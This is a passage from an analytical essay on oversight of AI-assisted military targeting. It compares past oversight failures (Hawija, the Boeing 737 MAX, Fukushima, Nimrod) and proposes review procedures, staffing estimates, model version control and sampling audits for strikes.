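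In its January 2025 report, the commission found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not verify what the Americans told them, according to Just Security. The Americans had advised that a strike at night was unlikely to kill civilians. The commission also found that Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister in 2015, had misinformed parliament, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

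These findings go much further than the British committee's. The commission could explain that the Dutch approval had been a weak check because a Dutch officer who relied entirely on American information could hardly catch an American mistake. But the commission took more than four years and had not seen everything.

During the inquiry, the defence ministry told the commission that someone had recorded over the video a Dutch F-16 shot on the morning after the strike. In late March 2025, two months after the report came out, the ministry announced that it had found the video. Copies had been in the mission's archives at two air bases throughout the inquiry.

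The commission reopened its work and concluded in a January 2026 addendum that the footage should have made clear at the time that civilian deaths were extremely likely. The minister and senior officials had watched parts of the footage on 9 June 2015, six days after the strike. The commission said the ministry's conduct had obstructed parliament's oversight to an unacceptable degree.

A separate commission under Harm Brouwer investigated the lost video and found no sign that anyone had hidden it on purpose. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confused terminology, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). Brouwer's commission also considered the footage less useful than video from an American drone. Sorgdrager's commission had received fragments of the F-16 video in a compilation, but nobody had recognised them.

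An innocent mistake is in some ways more worrying than a cover-up, because it could easily happen again. A reviewer who sends written requests depends on an official to understand each one and search the right archive. Reviewers of strikes should be able to search the archives themselves, with help from a specialist who knows how the air force names its recordings. The Dutch ministry now has an office to support outside inquiries and has promised to offer them information without waiting for a request. That should help, although the ministry will still choose what to offer.

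### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Access to files is of little use to a reviewer who can't understand them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. Before 2009, the FAA approved these employees individually and they dealt directly with the agency. Under the arrangement that covered the 737 MAX, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

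The MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it. Key FAA specialists did not learn the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

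A congressional inquiry found several cases in which Boeing employees working for the FAA had known of a safety concern and not passed it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. These employees had the technical knowledge, but they had to report bad news about a product to the company that paid them and needed to sell it.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually again and banned managers from interfering with their work. The results have been mixed. A group of experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The new law dealt mainly with design approval, so the accident is only indirect evidence about it, but the FAA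 had not caught the problems in the factory. In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

A body reviewing targeting software would face a similar shortage, because few people outside Palantir know Maven well. It could still use Palantir's engineers, much as crash investigators use a manufacturer's, if it chose them itself, had its own staff interpret their results, and stopped the company from punishing them for what they reported.

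### Fukushima and the ministry that promoted nuclear power

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. An official could regulate reactors for a few years and then move to another ministry job that depended on the reactors' success.

In 2008 the power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. It did not build higher defences, and it gave the regulator that estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, an earthquake sent a tsunami of about that height over the site, and three reactors melted down.

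Japan's parliament set up its own commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, with legal power to demand documents. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in about seven months. It called the accident man-made and found that the power companies had captured their regulator, partly because they knew far more about the plants than the regulator's officials did. The regulator had a reason to be lenient because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its lack of expertise made that leniency easy to justify.

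In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority. Most of the new body's first staff came from the old one, so it began with their knowledge and probably some of their habits. A new rule restricted staff from moving back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power, and in 2014 the authority absorbed a body of several hundred technical specialists.

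The new regulator has been stricter. Its staff noticed that the company running the Tsuruga plant had rewritten descriptions of rock samples used to judge whether a fault under a reactor was active. Without the expertise to assess the geology, the regulator would have had to take the company's word. In November 2024 it refused to let the reactor restart, its first formal rejection under the post-accident rules.

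Japan's nuclear regulator has not been completely independent, and the independence it does have has contributed to delays in restarting reactors. In 2022 it emerged that the regulator's officials had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the economy ministry before the commissioners took up the question in public. By the end of 2025 only about a quarter of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted, though this was partly due to court cases, local opposition and companies' decisions to close plants. A military would fear similar delays if an outside body had to approve its software, but a body that only reviewed strikes afterwards would not cause them.

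### Nimrod and a regulator inside the defence ministry

Both countries relied on civilian regulators. Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to separate similar duties internally after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the accident and reported in October 2009. He found that the ministry team managing the Nimrod was responsible for its safety as well as for cutting its costs and keeping enough aircraft available to fly. The team had hired BAE Systems to write a safety case, a document meant to show that someone had identified and dealt with every serious hazard. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved.

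The ministry had also hired an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without properly reading it. People at all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. The adviser therefore added little, and the reviewers who revalidated the Minab school added little for much the same reason.

In April 2010 the UK Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the rules for military flying and audits the people who buy, maintain and operate aircraft. Since 2015 it has been part of a wider Defence Safety Authority, which also investigates serious accidents. Many of its staff are serving aircrew and engineers, so neither security clearance nor expertise is much of an obstacle.

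It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, because fatal crashes are rare and Britain retired the Nimrod soon afterwards. But duties that Haddon-Cave found blurred now have named holders, and the Defence Safety Authority has published inquiries into fatal accidents, including one into the loss of a Red Arrows jet in 2018.

A similar office could test targeting software and review strikes without giving secrets to anyone outside the ministry. It would be independent of the commander who ordered a strike but not of the defence minister, who could cut it as Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testers. It would also have more trouble examining a minister's own decisions, which the British committee most needed to see after the drone strike.

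### Counting civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars has no security clearance and no power to demand documents. In November 2026 it tried to find out from public records whether AI had made American strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, compared strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase there used by US special forces. That date comes from Katrina Manson's book. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the last row, which divides deaths by strikes.

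| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this change could well be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four.

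American policy also changed around the same time. In March 2017 Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this had made "a huge difference". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. The looser rules applied to all the strikes after Maven's arrival but only some of the earlier ones.

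Shabibi could reduce this problem by starting the comparison in March 2017, when the looser rules already applied but Maven was not yet in use. That would leave only nine months of strikes from before Maven, and Shabibi still would not know which later strikes had used it, because the military keeps that secret. The study found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm, but because of these same problems it could have missed an improvement.

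Outside groups are better at establishing that civilians died. Airwars had documented the 2025 Yemen campaign strike by strike before the Pentagon published its count of civilian deaths, according to the group's *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But outsiders now have less official information to compare with their own. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, and it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

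### The records a reviewer would need

The military itself may be unable to say whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter.

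A spokesperson first told reporters there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the targeting technology.

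A reviewer would need at least four sets of records for each strike.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Logs | Whether AI proposed or ranked the target, what each officer opened, and how long approval took |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same inputs produce the same recommendation again, and how confident the model had to be |
| Source data, with dates | How old the intelligence was, who supplied it, and whether a correction existed elsewhere |
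| Rejected targets | How often people overruled the software, and why |

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence, so recording AI's involvement is possible. The label would have to stay with the information when an analyst copied it into a target folder.

Militaries may be least inclined to keep records of rejected targets, because they never struck them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings and a force strikes 600. A reviewer who sees only the 600 can't tell whether officers rejected the other 400 for good reasons or simply ran out of aircraft. If the records show that fresh imagery led officers to reject 60 of them as homes or clinics, human review is catching some of the software's mistakes. If officers rejected none, either the software was remarkably accurate or people were approving whatever it proposed. The reviewer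 could check a sample of the 600 to find out which.

Secrecy limits how widely a force can share these records, but a small, cleared team could still review them at a secure site after the strike. More readers mean more chances of a leak, though the best-known leak of a surveillance court order came in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, and not from the court. Intelligence from allies is harder to review because the ally may forbid its release to a reviewer. A force could refuse to use an ally's information to select targets unless reviewers can see it, though a small country might struggle to get the United States to agree.

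### Testing access and capture

A government could test how much access and expertise matter by adapting the proposed experiment with old strike files. A team of officers from another command and a team of cleared outsiders would each get the full records of about 200 strikes, and a third team would work only from public evidence.

If the cleared outsiders did no better than the team with public evidence, secrecy would poorly explain what outsiders miss, and money for witnesses and site visits would help more than clearances. If the officers found more of the errors than the cleared outsiders, the military could reasonably argue that the work needs its expertise. The outsiders could then hire former targeting staff and repeat the test.

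Capture takes years to develop, so a single trial would not detect it. A permanent review body could appoint its members at different times and mix a few old cases with known errors into their work each year. If members missed more of these errors the longer they served, the government should shorten their terms, even if the body lost some experience as a result. If they missed fewer, long terms would be worth keeping.

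## Is there time to divide the decision, and how could it be done?

An outside body can spend months examining a past strike, but a check before a strike has to fit into the time the force has. People usually object that modern war leaves too little time, without distinguishing staff capacity from delay. Capacity is the number of reviews a headquarters can finish in a day, and hiring more people raises it. Delay is how long a decision on a particular target has to wait, and extra people can shorten the queue but not the review itself.

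### Staff for a thousand reviews a day

Suppose a force hits 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as were hit on the first day in Iran. One reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 333 hours, or a day's work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. To cover breaks and days off, the headquarters might need 60 or 70 reviewers.

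Seventy reviewers is not many for a large military. In the Army's exercises, Maven let about 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000. If it saves a similar number of people in a war, a force could add 70 reviewers and still keep most of the saving. At the later pace in Iran of about 340 targets a day, the same reviews would occupy about 15 people a day.

Experienced people are harder to find than staff in general. Second checks helped experienced nurses much more than junior ones. But a force that moved 70 good analysts into reviewing would have fewer left to develop targets. It might then strike fewer targets, which would be a real loss if the ones it gave up mattered.

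### Which strikes can wait

If all 1,000 folders arrive at midnight and 14 reviewers are on duty at any time, the last folder gets its review almost 24 hours later. That delay is acceptable for a building if planners submit the folder two days ahead. But if a missile launcher will be out of sight in 15 minutes, even a reviewer who is free immediately can't finish a 20-minute review in time.

| Situation | Who sets the deadline | What a second authority could do |
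|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a building | Mostly the attacker | Examine the target in full |
| Launcher leaving a tunnel | The enemy | Make a short check for civilians nearby |
| Return fire at enemy artillery | The enemy | Approve the rules beforehand |
| Incoming missile | The enemy | Approve the system's settings beforehand |

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery officer and law student, makes a similar distinction for counterfire (attacks on enemy artillery) in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). A gun that has just fired is clearly a military objective, but it will soon move, so US legal guidance allows fewer precautions if commanders judge in good faith. When a unit searches for guns that have not fired, it has more time and must take more care.

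When a missile is approaching a ship, there is too little time for a second person's approval to be useful. Most buildings on a prepared target list can wait for a second approval, so delay is a weak reason to let one officer approve them alone.

### Haste of the force's own making

Attackers set some deadlines themselves, and as Human Rights Watch argues, those deadlines can't excuse skipping precautions. Otherwise a force could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

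Part of the hurry in Israel's Gaza campaign may have come from a decision about how fast to strike, rather than from anything the targets were about to do. Lauren Spink of CIVIC, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Israeli military used AI to generate new targets so it could keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list compiled over years. The Israeli military says its analysts make the final decisions and comply with the law.

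Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that, at Minab, AI carried faulty intelligence into operations quickly and left fewer chances to verify it. AI's role in that strike is still unknown, but the criticism of haste holds regardless, because the administration chose the date of the attack.

The counterargument is that hesitation also leads to deaths, as Deptula argued about the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar. An air-defence radar left working for another day can help shoot down an aircrew, and a launcher can be used to kill people in a city. A force may also need to hit many radars at once, because those still working would cover the gaps left by the ones it destroyed. The legal duty to take "feasible" precautions allows for these circumstances, and a rule that treated every fast attack as self-imposed haste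 would be unfair to a force whose enemy also uses AI.

The strength of this reply depends on what the target would do if the force left it alone for a day. Planners could record that for every target before a war starts. Reviewers would then check a radar first, while a warehouse that could be struck later would stay off the target list until someone had checked it.

AI could in principle provide some of this time by speeding up clerical work. Wavell Room, a British defence website, argues that saving time early to spend on the final decision isn't a full substitute for "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, which helps people see and understand more throughout the process. That seems right, but a commander who used the saved hours to compare old and new images would still be better off than one who used them to add targets.

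### Fielding: who can change the model

An office that doesn't run operations could decide which version of a model goes into use. The command using the software would request an update, and the separate office would test and release it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state should control versions itself, with the power to freeze a model or return to an earlier one. They are worried about suppliers, but the same controls would stop a command from changing its own software mid-campaign without anyone else reviewing the change.

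In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose tying a weapon's legal review to a registered record of the exact model that lawyers reviewed. If the model changed, a routine check would detect the change, and the system's authority to act would shrink or end. They have not yet run their planned simulations.

Current American policy instead favors rapid deployment. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered arrangements to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department's "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, could waive an internal rule requiring fresh review, so Congress would have to write the rule into law. The strategy does call for modular systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace quickly, which would also make it easier to restore an old model.

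Lawyers can't repeat a full weapons review every month. The testing office could instead run each new version on a fixed set of images with known contents, and send the version back to the lawyers if its error rate rose or the military planned to use it for something new. With 3,000 images, the office would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 7 per cent.

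The drawback is that operators keep an older model for longer, and it may misidentify more buildings. The test could also become unreliable without anyone noticing, if developers tuned the model to the test images or if the next war looked different from them. Even the first review may be shallow. In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis based on policy documents and 11 interviews with people in the Dutch military, Schipper (2025) found that thorough legal review of autonomous weapons before use was hard to achieve. The oversight framework he examined helped locate such gaps but didn't offer ways to close them.

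The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will be an early test of whether anyone wants this separation. Vincent reports that its planners intend to talk to Congress by 31 December 2026 about the command's powers to buy equipment. Congress could grant those powers on condition that somebody outside the command approves each AI model.

### Selection: how old is the entry?

Before a target goes forward, someone other than the person who nominated it should confirm where the information came from and when anyone last checked it. The Pentagon's law of war manual already lists reviewing approved targets "at reasonable intervals" among the possible precautions. Ezekannagha wants units to check their databases on a schedule and to name the person responsible at each level of command. She would also specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists and to the settings used to estimate civilian harm.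 That would make it harder for staff who want a strike to narrow the search for nearby schools.

An expiry date would help enforce the interval between checks. An entry that nobody had checked for 90 days would drop off the list until a second analyst attached a recent image. Checking 10,000 targets at 30 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours every three months, or roughly ten full-time analysts. It would also use satellite time that commanders want for other things. Analysts could evade the rule by renewing dates without looking at the images, so the record should show which image they opened.

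Software could help by showing its sources. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a system that would attach to each recommendation a justification that an officer can trace back to the data. Blycha and colleagues go further, proposing that a system reject any data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify.

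But a record with a verified origin can still be wrong. The entry for the Minab school would probably have passed such a check, because it was apparently a genuine, unaltered record from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that users compare an AI system's output with several sources. That comparison works only if the sources don't all draw on the same database.

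### Authorisation: a second signature and limits set in advance

A force could require approval from a second authority when a target passes certain thresholds. The obvious threshold is expected civilian harm, which American commanders already use to send decisions to someone more senior. Used alone, it would miss a school that staff mistook for a barracks, because they would estimate few civilian deaths and never send the target to the second authority. The force should therefore also require second approval when the data is old, the target is a building near homes or schools, or the recommendation rests mainly on AI.

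Staff who dislike the extra step may produce estimates that fall just below the threshold, as auditors in India did with pollution readings when they were paid by the plants they audited. An auditor could look for a suspicious cluster of estimates just under the threshold. The force also has to accept that it will sometimes lose a valid target while two people disagree.

*SecODD* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, requires two approvals for its highest-impact actions, such as changes that affect customers' systems. Blycha and colleagues describe how software could enforce a similar rule for weapons by splitting the digital permission to attack into shares. Each designated officer's system holds one share and releases it only after applying its rules. The attack can't proceed until enough shares are combined, so a single hacked component can't authorise force. But jamming could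 stop the shares from being combined, and two officers looking at the same false label would both release theirs.

With an autonomous weapon, the second authority must approve the area, the period and the class of target before launch. In the proposal by Blycha and colleagues, the weapon stores these limits on board, and its authorization expires when it reaches them, even if it has lost contact with its commander. Their worked example is a search and rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

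The limits matter because small risks add up. Suppose a drone hunting missile launchers in a valley wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees, and 200 civilian vehicles pass each hour. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18 per cent in an hour and 86 per cent in ten hours. An officer asked to approve a ten-hour operation should know both the error rate and the expected traffic.

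Tight limits have a military disadvantage, since a launcher that appears just after a one-hour limit expires gets away. They can also create false confidence, because the error rate may come from tests in a different landscape and traffic may triple when people start to flee.

### Five procedures for a unit

Some strikes leave time for only a few questions. An article on The Cove proposes procedures for Australian units in such cases. In its scenario, a recommendation arrives at 2:47 a.m. from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has never met the people who built the case. Even if the score is accurate, 6 in every 100 such targets are wrong.

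| Procedure | What the unit does | Likely cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each one | Takes seconds, but can become a ritual |
| Bias flag | Staff mark targets when the model has recently changed, or its training data came from a partner or an unknown source | Adds paperwork and does not stop the strike |
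| Second pair of eyes | Another officer must approve above a set threshold | Adds delay, and both officers may rely on one screen |
| Legal officer script | The lawyer asks five set questions | Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each |
| After-action review trigger | The unit records the model, score, checks and flags, and a higher headquarters combines the records | The unit writes its own record |

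The lawyer's best question is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". An honest answer would sometimes be no, and the procedure is worth having only if the commander will then hold fire. The last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. Asking it may lead someone to notice that there is time to find out.

The author calls the five "exemplars only" and invites units to adapt them. No unit has published a trial. The call-and-response would be the easiest to test in an exercise, by slipping in targets with an outdated source and counting how many commanders stop.

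### Review: records and deadlines the unit can't control

A body outside the unit should hold a copy of each strike's logs, or at least their hashes. In *SecODD*, logs go to a vault that the AI system can't rewrite, and auditors measure what share of the required records is available when an incident occurs. A military could measure this during training, before anyone needs the records. Each extra copy gives an enemy another opportunity to steal the logs. Even a perfect log won't show whether an officer who opened an image actually looked at it.

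Automatic triggers would start a review without a commander's decision. They could include a credible report of a civilian death, a weapon landing close to a protected site, or an officer overriding an alert about old data. Reviewing overrides would catch some bad approvals even when nobody died. The triggers would create a lot of work. Allegations of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria alone led to roughly two American assessments a day between 2014 and 2018. Staff would need to sort the cases quickly, and a command could hide a case by rejecting it at that stage, so an outside reviewer should check a sample of the rejected cases.

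For the most serious strikes, the investigator should come from outside the command and send the report to the command and an overseer at the same time. To prevent delays, the military could have a deadline, such as 90 days, to publish a summary, with secret details in an annex for the legislature.

A fixed deadline can force officials to issue a weak report, because witnesses in a war zone are hard to reach. It can also interfere with a prosecution. Officials could meet the deadline with two pages that contain nothing useful, or classify the whole report. To make such evasion harder, the rule could require a named official to give the legislature written reasons for each delay and each omission.

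Two proposals for overseeing autonomous cyber weapons could serve as models. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose requiring that the legislature be notified within 72 hours. That is long enough to establish that a system acted, but rarely long enough to establish why. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) borrows from a European Union law that provides for independent audits of large online platforms and gives researchers access to their data. Neither proposal has been put into practice, and military secrecy would restrict access far more than platforms' trade secrets do.

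### Auditing 59 approvals

Investigations start with strikes that someone has complained about. A random audit can find errors that nobody has reported, and it needs few people. If a share *p* of approvals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of the wrong ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of approvals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. An auditor who examines 59 approvals therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At 20 minutes each, the checks take about 20 hours, or one shift for three people. If only 1 per cent of approvals are wrong, the auditor must examine 299 to have the same chance.

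Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. Three mistakes among 59 approvals would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 14 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. An auditor who misses a third of them would need to examine 89 approvals for the same assurance, and one who relies on the same outdated database might find no mistakes however many approvals they examine.

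The auditor should draw the sample at random after the approvals are final, so that the unit can't prepare the chosen folders. For planned strikes, this could happen the evening before. If the auditor found an error, the list would be held up while staff found out whether it was isolated, which is a serious drawback if the force has to postpone an operation. A commander will be tempted to call every error isolated, so the auditor should make that decision.

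An audit of this size is much better at detecting that a list has many errors than at finding a single one. If one school were the only mistake among 1,000 targets, a sample of 59 would include it about 6 per cent of the time. But the school at Minab reportedly came from a list on which many entries were years out of date, and three people could have discovered that in a day.
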